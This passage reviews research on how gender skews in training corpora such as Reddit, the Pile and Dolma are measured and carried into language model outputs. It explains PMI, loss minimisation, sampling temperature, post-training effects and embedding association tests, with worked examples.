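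Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were more similar to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized difference. The same was true, less strongly, of 538 words for personality traits and 252 verbs for things people do.

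Words for women were also more similar to traits considered typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits considered typical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally similar to both. In this corpus, writers seem to describe men with the whole range of human traits and women with a narrower set.

The result remained when Bailey and colleagues removed words like "he" from the list, so the generic masculine does not explain it. They also report that the words for men were not significantly more frequent in the corpus than the words for women. This is compatible with the pronoun counts if their comparison weighted each word equally, so that "laddie" mattered as much as "he", whereas a pronoun count depends entirely on a few very common words.

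Bailey and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that men's writing caused this bias, because they found about the same bias in a corpus of medical research and clinical notes, where they presume that men wrote an even larger share. This evidence is indirect, since they did not measure who wrote either corpus and medical writing differs from the web in many other ways. They suggest repeating the analysis on text written only by women and text written only by men, which would be a much better test.

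*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) extended this work to about 100,000 English words and phrases. It compared people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with the term's gender association in 12 language models, including older word embeddings. Abstract terms leaned male in all 12. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness rating of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. The correlation is weak (−0.17), so gender association accounts for about 3% of the variation in concreteness.

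Guilbeault and Desikan also suggest a mechanism, based on 11 million images they collected by searching for 40,000 of the words. Abstract ideas are hard to photograph, so pictures of them more often show a person, and people in online pictures are more often men. An idea can acquire a male association this way even if nobody believes it has to do with men.

### Two ways to measure an association

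To find out how a corpus links an occupation to gender, researchers usually count co-occurrences, such as how often "he" or "she" appears within ten words of "teacher". Two common ways of turning these counts into a measure sometimes give opposite answers.

The co-occurrence share is the percentage of gendered pronouns near a word that belong to one gender. If 500 of the 1,000 gendered pronouns near "teacher" are male, the male share is 50%.

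Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the co-occurrences with the number that chance would produce. For a gender *g* and a word *w*:

PMI(g,w) = log[P(g,w) / (P(g)P(w))]

Imagine listing every pair of a gendered pronoun and a word near it, and drawing one pair at random. P(g,w) is the probability that the pair has both that gender and that word, while P(g) and P(w) are the probabilities of each alone. If gender and word are unrelated, P(g,w) equals P(g) times P(w), the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Dividing the top and bottom by P(w) gives an easier version:

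PMI(g,w) = log[P(g|w) / P(g)]

This is the gender's share near the word, divided by its share in the whole corpus. Now take a corpus in which 70% of all gendered pronouns are male, as in the Pile. With natural logarithms, occupations with different splits get these values:

| Male/female share near the occupation | PMI with male | PMI with female |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 70/30 | 0 | 0 |
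| 60/40 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| 50/50 | −0.34 | 0.51 |
| 30/70 | −0.85 | 0.85 |

An occupation with the same 70/30 split of male to female pronouns as the corpus has zero PMI with either gender, although "he" appears near it more than twice as often as "she". An occupation with an even split looks female, because female pronouns are 1.67 times as common near it as in the rest of the corpus. Even an occupation with 60% male pronouns looks slightly female.

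Both measures are valid. The share shows which gendered pronoun is more likely when one appears near a word, which is closer to what a model learns to predict. PMI shows whether a word occurs with one gender more than other words do, which is useful for finding the vocabulary that sets men and women apart. A claim that a corpus "associates" an occupation with women could be based on either measure, so readers need to know which one was used.

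In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) scored words in the Pile by subtracting their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "he" from their PMI with "she". A score close to zero meant that a word was about equally associated with both pronouns. They then tested 28 models on sentences made only of such words. For example, 22 of the models gave "We appreciate that he's here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "she's". Across their tests, the models treated the male and female versions about equally in only 9% to 41% of cases.

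Belem and colleagues conclude that gender-related words cannot be the only source of bias, but they don't identify the others. The overall surplus of "he" is an obvious candidate, because their word score subtracts it. A word that scores zero appears with the corpus's usual mix of pronouns, which in the Pile is about 70/30 in favor of "he". A model that had learned only that mix would assign "he" 2.3 times the probability of "she", and they count any ratio above 1.65 as bias.

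### Politicians on Reddit

Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, measured mentions, tone and vocabulary separately. They collected 10.5 million comments posted in 24 subreddits between July 2018 and December 2019, about 70% of them from r/politics. They then used software to match names and pronouns in the comments to politicians in Wikidata, a public database.

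By their counts, women received 1.8 million of the 13.8 million mentions, or 13%. They also give a figure of 16%, which may be the share of comments that mention at least one woman. The skew is large either way, but most of it comes from politics rather than Reddit, since only 18% of the politicians in Wikidata were women. A woman in the database was about as likely as a man to be mentioned at all (6.5% against 6.2%), and the typical number of comments per politician was similar for both. Much of the remaining gap is due to Donald Trump, who appears in 3.2 million of the comments. Without those mentions, women's share would be about 17%.

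The true share could be higher than 13%, because the software may have been better at recognising men than women. When Marjanovic and colleagues checked it by hand, it identified the right woman only half the time, and they estimate that they captured about 31% of the discussion of female politicians.

Comments about men and women hardly differed in tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average positivity of the words was 0.325 in comments about men and 0.314 in comments about women. Left-leaning subreddits were more likely to be positive about women, and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned, was more likely to be positive about men, but both effects were very weak. So this part of Reddit had a large mention skew and almost no valuation skew, at least as far as software can detect tone.

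The differences were in how commenters named and described men and women. They used only the surname in 70% of mentions of men and 22% of mentions of women, and only the first name in 2% of mentions of men and 25% of mentions of women. Marjanovic and colleagues suspect that this reflects a lack of respect. Some of the difference may instead come from commenters writing "Hillary" because "Clinton" could also mean Bill Clinton.

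The comparison of descriptions used a version of PMI that counts how many different politicians a word describes, so that "Somalian" does not become a female word because of one well-known congresswoman. Among the 100 words most typical of women, 19 were about the body, 7 about clothing and 6 about family. Among the 100 most typical of men, the numbers were 3, 0 and 0. Words about work or political beliefs made up 20 of the men's 100 words and 7 of the women's.

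These lists show which words are distinctive, not which are common. Commenters could have discussed women's policies in most comments and still produced a list full of clothes if they almost never mentioned men's clothes. The scores are also hard to compare between genders because 81% of the politicians mentioned were men, so a word used only for men could score no more than 0.21. The most masculine word, "bloke", scored 0.17, while "pantsuit" scored 1.41 for women, yet "bloke" is the more one-sided word. Given the share of men, these scores imply that about 96% of the politicians described with "bloke" were men and about 77% of those described with "pantsuit" were women.

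The study does not show whether men or women wrote the comments. But Marjanovic and colleagues cite research on amateur fiction published online, in which female characters were more likely to be described as weak, submissive or childish, whatever the author's gender.

### Two forums about dating

Two communities can discuss the same topic and describe men and women very differently. In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) trained separate word embeddings on the comments of individual subreddits. These included r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum about "sexual strategy" for men (2.8 million comments), and r/dating_advice, whose rules forbid sexist remarks (1.4 million comments). For each adjective, the researchers subtracted its similarity to words for men from its similarity to words for women, then grouped the most one-sided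 adjectives by theme.

On r/TheRedPill, the adjectives closest to women included "casual" and "flirtatious", and those closest to men included "visionary" and "tactician". The top three themes for women were anatomy, sexual relationships and judgements of appearance, which ranked 25th, 30th and 40th for men. Power was the top theme for men but ranked 61st for women.

Ferrer and colleagues found weaker differences on r/dating_advice, and these were less flattering to men. Groups of words close to men included "irresponsible, erratic, unreliable, impulsive" and "narcissistic, misogynistic, egotistical, arrogant". No comparable theme stood out for women. If a model were trained on both forums, its training data would therefore include contempt for women from one and complaints about men from the other.

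The method has limits. It ranks words by how one-sided they are, and some of those words are rare. "Tactician" appeared 29 times in the 2.8 million comments, while "casual" appeared 6,773 times. Embeddings also don't capture what a sentence asserts, so "He was never abusive" brings "abusive" closer to men just as "he was abusive" does. People ask for dating advice when something has gone wrong, so the negative words may describe a few bad partners rather than the users' opinion of men in general.

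Standard tests, which check for a ready-made list of stereotypes, would have missed much of this skew. Ferrer and colleagues searched r/TheRedPill for stereotypes that other researchers had found in news text. They found that men were linked with careers and women with family, but they found no significant link between men and science or between women and the arts.

### What goes without saying

People mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone assumes. In an experiment on colour words, people shown a single yellow banana never called it "the yellow banana", but they almost always called a blue one "the blue banana". Anyone who counted colours in their descriptions would conclude that bananas are usually blue.

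In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) investigated whether writers specify a worker's gender when it is unusual for the job, as in "female carpenter" or "male nurse", and otherwise write just "carpenter" or "nurse". They searched 119 billion words of Reddit comments and 3 billion words of Wikipedia for 37 occupations, and used a grammar program to find mentions with "male", "female" or a similar word attached. They compared the results with US labour statistics on who does each job.

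On Reddit, the more women there were in an occupation, the more often writers put "female" or "male" beside it, with a correlation of about 0.5. Surprise would explain "male nurse", but not why "female nurse" is also more common than its equivalent in male-dominated jobs. How one-sided an occupation was, in either direction, barely correlated with mentions of gender (0.13). On Wikipedia, the effects were weak or absent.

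Ju and colleagues conclude that writers think of jobs done mostly by women as more "gendered", which fits Bailey's finding that men are the default. They also read 80 of the Reddit threads. Some discussed the gender balance of a profession. Others contained offensive language, which was more common in threads about jobs associated with women. Some of the extra mentions of "female nurse" therefore come from sexual or insulting remarks that have little to do with nursing.

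Their result does not rule out the blue banana idea. In an occupation where only 2% of workers are women, writers could label every woman and still mention gender in only 2% of cases. A job done mostly by one gender can therefore have few labels even if writers add them only when the worker's gender is surprising. A better test would compare how often writers label female and male carpenters, but when they write just "carpenter", that person's gender is usually unknown.

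Labels can be a misleading guide to whom a text is about, as Llama 2's training data shows. More documents contain "he" than "she", but among documents with any word from a list of terms for gender and sex, 50% contain "female" and 39% contain "male". The five most frequent terms for sexual orientation are "gay", "lesbian", "lgbt", "lgbtq" and "queer". Meta left out "straight" because it has too many other meanings, but "heterosexual" is not in the top five either. These counts don't reflect how common each orientation is, because writers rarely state that someone is heterosexual when readers already assume it.

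The same caution applies to gender. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences about nurses, 900 are about women and 100 are about men. If writers add "female" to 1% of the women and "male" to 25% of the men, the text contains 9 mentions of a "female nurse" and 25 of a "male nurse". Counting these labels would suggest that about three quarters of nurses are men, even though most of the pronouns would be "she". A model trained on these sentences could learn both patterns, assigning a higher probability to "male" than to "female" before "nurse", and to "she" than to "he" after it.

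## How training turns frequencies into associations

Training brings a language model's probabilities for "she" and "he" after "the nurse said that" close to how often each word follows that phrase in the corpus, because it penalises any other probabilities. The model does not store a table of these frequencies. A mention skew in the corpus therefore becomes a skew in the model's predictions, even if no author held an opinion about nurses. The size of the skew can change, though. Some models lean further towards men than their training text does, and some assistants lean the other way.

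### Why predicting the next token reproduces frequencies

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The guest said that" and continue with a gendered pronoun, which is "he" in 700 of them and "she" in 300. Ignore all other continuations, and let *q* be the probability that the model assigns to "he". For each sentence, the training software calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual pronoun. The average loss is

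L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model assigns 50% to "he", 0.61 at 70% and 0.76 at 90%. At 99% it rises to 1.39, because the 300 sentences with "she" then have a very high loss. The loss is lowest when *q* equals the frequency in the corpus, 0.7.

The individual updates give the same result. Each "he" pushes the model towards "he" with a strength proportional to 1 − q, and each "she" pushes it back with a strength proportional to q. When q is 0.5, the pushes are equally strong, but "he" is more common, so q rises. When q is 0.9, q falls because each "she" pushes much harder, which more than makes up for its rarity (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 against 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The pushes cancel when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 0.7.

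In a real corpus, most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, so the model has no frequencies to copy for them and has to treat similar contexts alike. Its prediction after "the falconer remarked that" may depend on sentences about guests, hunters or people in general, and nobody chooses which of these it depends on.

A model's individual predictions can be unreliable, but if training has reached its lowest loss, the average probability of "he" across the training contexts should match the actual share of "he" in them. The model might give too much probability to "he" after "falconer" and too little after "hunter", but these errors should roughly cancel out. There is therefore no reason to expect next-token prediction alone to amplify the overall skew.

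### A general lean and a contextual lean

The log-odds of "he" over "she" are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They are zero when both pronouns are equally likely and positive when "he" is more likely. For a context *c*, Bayes' rule splits them into two parts:

log[P(he|c) / P(she|c)] = log[P(he) / P(she)] + log[P(c|he) / P(c|she)]

The log-odds of "he" over "she" in a context c is the sum of a general part and a context part. The general part, log[P(he)/P(she)], depends only on how common each pronoun is in the corpus. When "he" is more common, this part favors "he" equally in every context, which produces a male default. The context part, log[P(c|he)/P(c|she)], compares the share of each pronoun's uses that occur in that context. It equals the context's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "he" minus its PMI with "she", and it produces stereotypes.

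Here is the split for three invented contexts in a corpus where 70% of the pronouns are "he":

| Context | "He"/"she" | Log-odds | General part | Context part | "He" with no general part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plumber said that" | 95/5 | 2.94 | 0.85 | 2.10 | 89% |
| "The guest said that" | 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| "The nurse said that" | 10/90 | −2.20 | 0.85 | −3.04 | 5% |

The last column shows the result if a developer balanced the two pronouns overall but didn't change the context parts. The guest would be equally likely to be a man or a woman, but the plumber would still usually be a man, and the nurse would be a woman even more often. If the developer removed the context parts instead, all three would be men 70% of the time.

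Some tests of models make the same separation. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of stereotypes in European languages, first estimates how often a model chooses the masculine version of a sentence by default, then measures how far each stereotype shifts that rate. If the default is 60% and sentences based on the stereotype "women are neat" come out masculine 45% of the time, the model's choices shift 15 points towards the stereotype. The 45% alone would make the model look almost neutral.

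*Guilt by Association* (2026) measured the effect of context by adding a gendered concept to a sentence about a person. In base models, this moved the log-odds towards the stereotyped pronoun by 0.81 on average when the sentence linked the concept to the person, and by 0.66 when the concept merely appeared in the scene. If these are natural logarithms, a shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds. When the models wrote out an answer, a female-associated concept in the scene raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, which only partly offset the models' usual lean away from female answers.

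### When the context should not matter

Belem and colleagues built sentences from words with similar PMI for "he" and "she", so the context should contribute almost nothing to a model's preference between the two pronouns. A general lean toward "he" could explain why 22 of 28 models preferred "he" in one of these sentences, but then models trained on the Pile should also prefer the male version of most of them.

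The full results don't fit this prediction. On about 3,700 very short sentences, Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile, gave "she" a clearly higher probability than "he" more often than the reverse, by 21 percentage points. OLMo-7B leaned female by 48 points and MPT 30B by 58, but OPT 6.7B and Mixtral leaned male by about 50. Belem and colleagues also tested sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, two older collections about people in various occupations, after removing those with strongly gendered words. All the models leaned male on these sentences, by more than 40 points.

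A surplus of "he" in the whole corpus is not enough to predict which pronoun a model will favor. One possible reason is that the surplus differs between kinds of text. "He" may be much more common in sentences about workers than in short remarks about someone's day, even if no single word in either is strongly gendered. ChatGPT wrote the short sentences and was told to use "she" in some and "he" in others. It may also have chosen combinations of words that suit one pronoun, which a word-by-word score would miss.

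Belem and colleagues found that neither model size nor removing duplicate documents from the training data had a consistent effect. Requiring the words to be less gendered made almost no difference on the shortest sentences.

### How sampling enlarges a skew

A model only provides probabilities, and other software uses them to choose each token. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly that software favours likely tokens. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ratio between the two pronouns becomes

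[P(he) / P(she)]^(1/T)

This is the same as dividing the log-odds by T. At temperature 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. If the software always takes the likeliest token, it becomes 100/0. The table shows the percentage of "he" for three starting points:

| Temperature | 55/45 in the model | 70/30 in the model | 90/10 in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 90% |
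| 0.7 | 57% | 77% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| Always the likeliest token | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Other settings can have a similar effect by discarding unlikely tokens. With "top-p" sampling at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92%, the software keeps only "he", so "she" can never appear there.

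The first pronoun can also decide a character's gender for a whole story, since later pronouns almost always match it. If software always picks the most likely token, a model that assigns a 45% probability to a guest being female could therefore produce a thousand stories about male guests.

Sampling at temperature 1, without discarding any tokens, preserves the model's probabilities on average. If the output under these settings is more skewed than the training text, something other than sampling must have caused the difference, such as the training itself or the way researchers counted.

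### From Dolma to OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the link between gender and occupation from the Dolma corpus, about 3% of which comes from Reddit, into three models. The base model, OLMo 7B, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted words such as "she", "uncle" and "wife" in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

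They then had the models write about people in the same occupations. For the base model, they used 23 unfinished sentences, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter". Some of these praised or criticised the worker. They tried four sampling settings and collected 50 responses for each combination, for more than 3 million texts in total across the three models.

Thaler and colleagues calculated a stereotype score by averaging, across occupations, the distance between the male share and 50%. A score of 0.25 means that occupations have a 75/25 split on average, in either direction.

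| | Average stereotype score | Women's share compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | – |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT (trained further on example answers) | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (then on better and worse answers) | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model amplified the skew, with a typical split of 85/15 instead of 75/25. Women's share fell most in farming, fishing and forestry (by 15.7 points) and in installation and repair (14.1 points). It rose only in cleaning, by 2.7 points.

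Sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Thaler and colleagues report amplification under all four sampling settings they used, including plain sampling at temperature 1. They also found that the settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, but temperature could still have had an effect. Occupations differ so much that even a shift of several points at temperature 0.7 would account for only a small part of the total variation.

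Some of the amplification may come from how the responses were counted. Thaler and colleagues discarded any response that contained both male and female words. Suppose each response has two gendered words, and each word independently has a 75% chance of being male. Then 56% of responses have only male words, 6% have only female words, and the other 38% are discarded. Of the remaining responses, 90% are male, even though only 75% of the gendered words the model produced were male. Real responses often describe one person, so their gendered words are more likely to match and the effect would usually be smaller.

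The Dolma count has a different problem, which is that it includes gendered words that don't refer to the worker. In "The nurse told him to sit down", "him" refers to the patient. Such sentences pull an occupation's score towards the general mix of pronouns, so the corpus may link "nurse" with women more strongly than the count suggests. In a model's response to a prompt about a nurse, gendered words are more likely to refer to the nurse.

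Scores for whole sectors may also hide skew in individual occupations. Cleaning scored only 0.02 in Dolma, although one of its four occupations is "homemaker". Its female and male occupations probably cancel out.

### What post-training changed

The Instruct model has the same average stereotype score as Dolma, 0.25, but its skew mostly runs the other way. It wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. The score does not show this reversal because it does not measure direction, so reports should always give it alongside the change in women's share.

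The reversal was also uneven across occupations. Women's share in the Instruct model's texts was 52 percentage points higher than in Dolma for the life and social sciences, but only 10 points higher for construction and 7 for installation and repair. In terms of the log-odds, post-training seems to have moved the general part towards women while leaving some of the context part in place. The model mentions women more often overall, but still associates some jobs with men more strongly than others.

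Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. In the example answers used to train the SFT model, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. The male share was 72% for computing and mathematics, while 52% of the gendered words for installation and repair were female. The Instruct model also learned from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Male words were more common than female words in both, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones.

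A model that reproduced the frequencies in these texts would still mention men more often than women. Training on pairs instead makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. If the rejected answers contain more male words, this can push the model away from male words, and the frequencies in the data don't determine how far. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers had this kind of effect, but did not test it.

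The prompts are another possible cause. The base model received unfinished sentences, because it could not reliably follow instructions, while the two assistants received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter". *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models shifted from "he" towards "they" when the prompt contained instructions and mentioned gender, as a bias test often does. Thaler and colleagues did not mention gender in their requests, but their comparison would be more convincing if they had also given the assistants the unfinished sentences.

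The study shows a strong correlation between the corpus and the base model, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. Both could reflect unmeasured features of the occupations. A stronger test is to change the pronouns near an occupation and retrain the model, as in *Rewriting History* (2025).

### Amplification without sampling

Researchers can avoid the problems of sampling and counting by reading a model's probabilities directly. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* with models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The English sentence "I have become a student" gives no grammatical clue to the speaker's gender, but the Italian translation needs "diventata" for a woman or "diventato" for a man.

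The models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count the masculine and feminine forms of each word. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of a word's uses, depending on the language. To measure the models' predictions from text alone, the researchers replaced the encoded audio with zeros. A Transformer model then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, which was higher than their share of the training data. Models with a different audio component, called a Conformer, gave them 63% to 64%, which was lower than that share.

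Training on skewed text therefore doesn't always amplify the skew. The comparison between the designs is imperfect, since the Transformer translated into several languages and each Conformer into only one. Even the Transformer may not have amplified the skew, because the counts include every use of a word, not only those where speakers describe themselves. If most of the speakers in the dataset were men, the correct probability for a speaker could be higher than 71%.

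Conti and colleagues also asked whether the models copied the frequency of each word, and concluded that they had instead learned a broad tendency towards masculine forms. Their main evidence is that in 86% to 92% of the cases where the Transformer used a feminine form, the masculine form of the same word was more common in the training data. In one example, the masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the combined uses of "diventato" and the feminine "diventata". Without audio, the model gave "diventato" a probability of 85%, but with audio it gave "diventata" 99%.

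This evidence is less direct than it looks, because the full model also had the speaker's voice as input. It could have learned the exact frequency of every word and still chosen the feminine form when the speaker was a woman. Comparing those frequencies, word by word, with the probabilities the model gave without audio would better test whether it copied them.

The training task can affect the skew too. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained pairs of models on the same text, including 80 billion tokens from Reddit, which made up 4.7% of the main training stage. Each pair had a decoder, which predicts the next token as chatbots do, and an encoder, which fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. On Winogender sentences, both kinds leaned male, but the encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often. Among the decoders, the share of male pronouns fell steadily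 as the models grew from 17 million to 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

Weller and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely pronoun. A model that gave "he" a 55% probability in every sentence would get the same result as one that gave it 95%. Recording only the top choice is the most extreme form of amplification by sampling, so a small change in probabilities could look like a large change in bias.

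### Female animals in AI stories

In August 2026, Nield's *'Virtually Absent'* in ScienceAlert reported that AI models nearly erase female characters from children's stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, the study it covered, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, using up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal in 23,800 stories. They compared the results with continuations of a nearly identical line by 1,327 people, mostly recruited through the data journalism site The Pudding.

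| | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 99% |
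| All six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |

The models used male pronouns about as often as people did, but female pronouns much less often. More than half of the models' female animals were cats, and 8 of their 3,400 bears were female. Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. The difference is closer to five times when only river stories are compared, since the prompt given to people always sent the animal to a river, and 2.8% of the animals in the models' river stories were female.

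Changing the temperature made little difference. At temperature 1, the default for five of the six models, sampling should not amplify a skew, so the male lean must already be in these models' probabilities. The experiment provides less evidence about other temperatures, because most of the tests ran only from 0.75 to 1.25. By the formula above, temperatures at the ends of that range would change a 95/5 split to about 98/2 or 91/9, a small difference when more than half the stories have no gendered animal.

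Finkley and colleagues think developers may train models to use neutral language to avoid bias, and that this removes female characters while leaving many male ones. But neutral language would not change the ratio of male to female characters if it replaced "he" and "she" equally often. The comparison between models doesn't clearly support their explanation either. Olmo 3 was the most neutral, and its male share was closest to people's. Mistral Medium was also very neutral and had almost no female animals. GPT-5.1 had few female animals too, although it was the least neutral.

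The study did not test any base models, so it is unclear whether the skew comes from pretraining or post-training. The large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which come from the same company, suggests that a developer's choices matter, but their pretraining data may also differ. Walsh told the University of Washington that the explanation is a hypothesis, since researchers can only test most of these models from the outside.

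Nield reports that male animals appear twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books. That would be a male share of 67%, well below the models' 95%. Popular books are only a tiny part of a training corpus, though, so this comparison doesn't directly measure amplification. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could count the pronouns used for talking animals in it and compare them with those in the model's stories.

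### Tests of a model's internal numbers

Associations can also be measured without asking a model to write or predict anything. The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017. It uses four lists of words, such as science words (X), arts words (Y), male words (A) and female words (B). For each science or arts word *w*, it subtracts the word's average similarity to the female words from its average similarity to the male words:

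s(w) = mean similarity to A − mean similarity to B

The result of the test is the difference between the two topics, divided by how much the scores vary:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y

Suppose science words are 0.06 closer to male words on average, arts words are 0.02 closer to female words, and the standard deviation is 0.05. Then d = 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether the result could be chance, researchers shuffle the words between the science and arts lists many times and count how often they get a difference at least as large.

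WEAT needs one list of numbers for each word, but in a modern language model those numbers change with the surrounding sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, puts the words into simple sentences such as "This is a nurse" and compares the numbers for whole sentences instead.

Neither test detects a general lean toward male words. If every science and arts word moved 0.10 closer to the male words, the change would cancel out and d would still be 1.6. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets tiny differences produce a high score if the words within each list are similar enough. The results also depend on the lists, so a test of science and arts words cannot detect an unexpected association with, say, unreliability.

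A bias score also may not predict a model's behaviour. Thaler and colleagues cite research showing that such scores may not correlate strongly with a model's performance on practical tasks, and that attempts to lower them can rearrange the bias instead of removing it. A low WEAT score is therefore poor evidence that a model would treat men and women equally when choosing whom to hire.

Even two tests of a model's output can give different results. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) asked models directly about gender associations in four countries, and the models' answers correlated strongly with surveys of people there (0.81 on average). When the prompts left gender implicit, six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men. A model can therefore accurately describe how people see an occupation and still write about men more often than that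 description suggests.

### Associations with abstract words

Guilbeault and Desikan used a method related to WEAT to show that abstract terms lean male. They scored a large vocabulary, most of which has no obvious connection to gender, instead of a few chosen lists. The overall correlation between gender association and concreteness was weak (−0.17).

The correlation was only −0.085 for single words, and one of the 12 models showed a slight reversal. For phrases it was −0.252, but about half of that disappeared after accounting for the frequency, length and part of speech of the words in them. The pattern was fairly consistent across topics. Guilbeault and Desikan divided the single words into 35 themes, and in 33 of them the most abstract third leaned more male than the most concrete third. For example, among words for communication, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were concrete and leaned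 female, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were abstract and leaned male. They also found the pattern in word embeddings for Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.27.

When people and language models named whatever came to mind in response to a word, more abstract words led to more male-associated responses, even though the task did not mention gender.

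A correlation this weak is almost useless for judging any particular word, but it could affect tests that compare whole lists. If the science words in a WEAT are more abstract than the arts words, part of the result may reflect that difference rather than a stereotype about science. Researchers could check this by using lists that people rate as equally concrete.

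## Experiments that change whose text a model is trained on

The correlation that Thaler and colleagues found between Dolma and OLMo may come from the subjects discussed alongside each occupation rather than from the gendered words near it. Text about nurses is often also about children and caring, and a model might associate nurses with women through those subjects, even if "she" never appeared near "nurse".

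Comparing models trained on different corpora doesn't isolate the effect of authorship either. If a model trained on Reddit leans further towards men than one trained on Wikipedia, the cause could be who wrote the text, but it could also be differences in subjects, document length, slang or how often the text mentions people.

An intervention changes one feature of the training text and leaves the rest alone. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can return to a checkpoint, edit the text that came next and retrain the model on it in the same order. If they also retrain it on the unedited text, the edit is the only systematic difference between the two runs. However, *Rewriting History* reports that even repeated runs from the same checkpoint on identical text gave different results, probably because of how the work was divided among processors.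 Researchers therefore need several runs of each version to tell an effect from noise.

### Text by men and text by women

*Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique* (Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea, 2022) is the most direct test of the effect of authorship. The researchers took BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words, and trained it further on 50,000 texts by men or 50,000 texts by women. Some were blog posts whose authors gave their gender in their profiles. The others were Reddit comments from 2014 and 2015 by people who had written something like "i am a female". The researchers repeated each experiment with five random samples.

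They then used SEAT, the sentence-based association test, to measure whether the models linked men with careers and women with family. One version of the test uses first names and the other uses words such as "man" and "woman". A score of zero means no difference:

| Further training | First names | Words for men and women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
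| Men's blogs | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Women's blogs | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Men's Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Women's Reddit comments | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Men's text clearly increased the measured bias, while women's text changed it little. Women's blogs lowered the average by 0.03, and women's Reddit comments raised it by 0.03.

Garimella and colleagues warn that training BERT further can be unstable, so repeating the experiment may change some results slightly. They give averages without the spread between runs, so readers can't tell whether a change of 0.03 means anything. The gap between men's and women's text is harder to dismiss, because the researchers also tried 10,000 and 30,000 texts, and men's text gave the higher average at every size from both sources. With more Reddit comments, the average rose from 0.37 to 0.50 for men's text but only from 0.30 to 0.32 for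 women's.

The averages ignore the direction of the bias. After training on women's blogs, BERT mostly linked words for women with careers, which reverses the stereotype but still counted as bias. If reversed links count as negative instead, the average is about 0.12 for women's blogs and 0.25 for women's Reddit comments, both below the original 0.29, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for men's. Women's Reddit comments therefore slightly lowered the bias if reversed links count as negative, but slightly raised it if direction is ignored.

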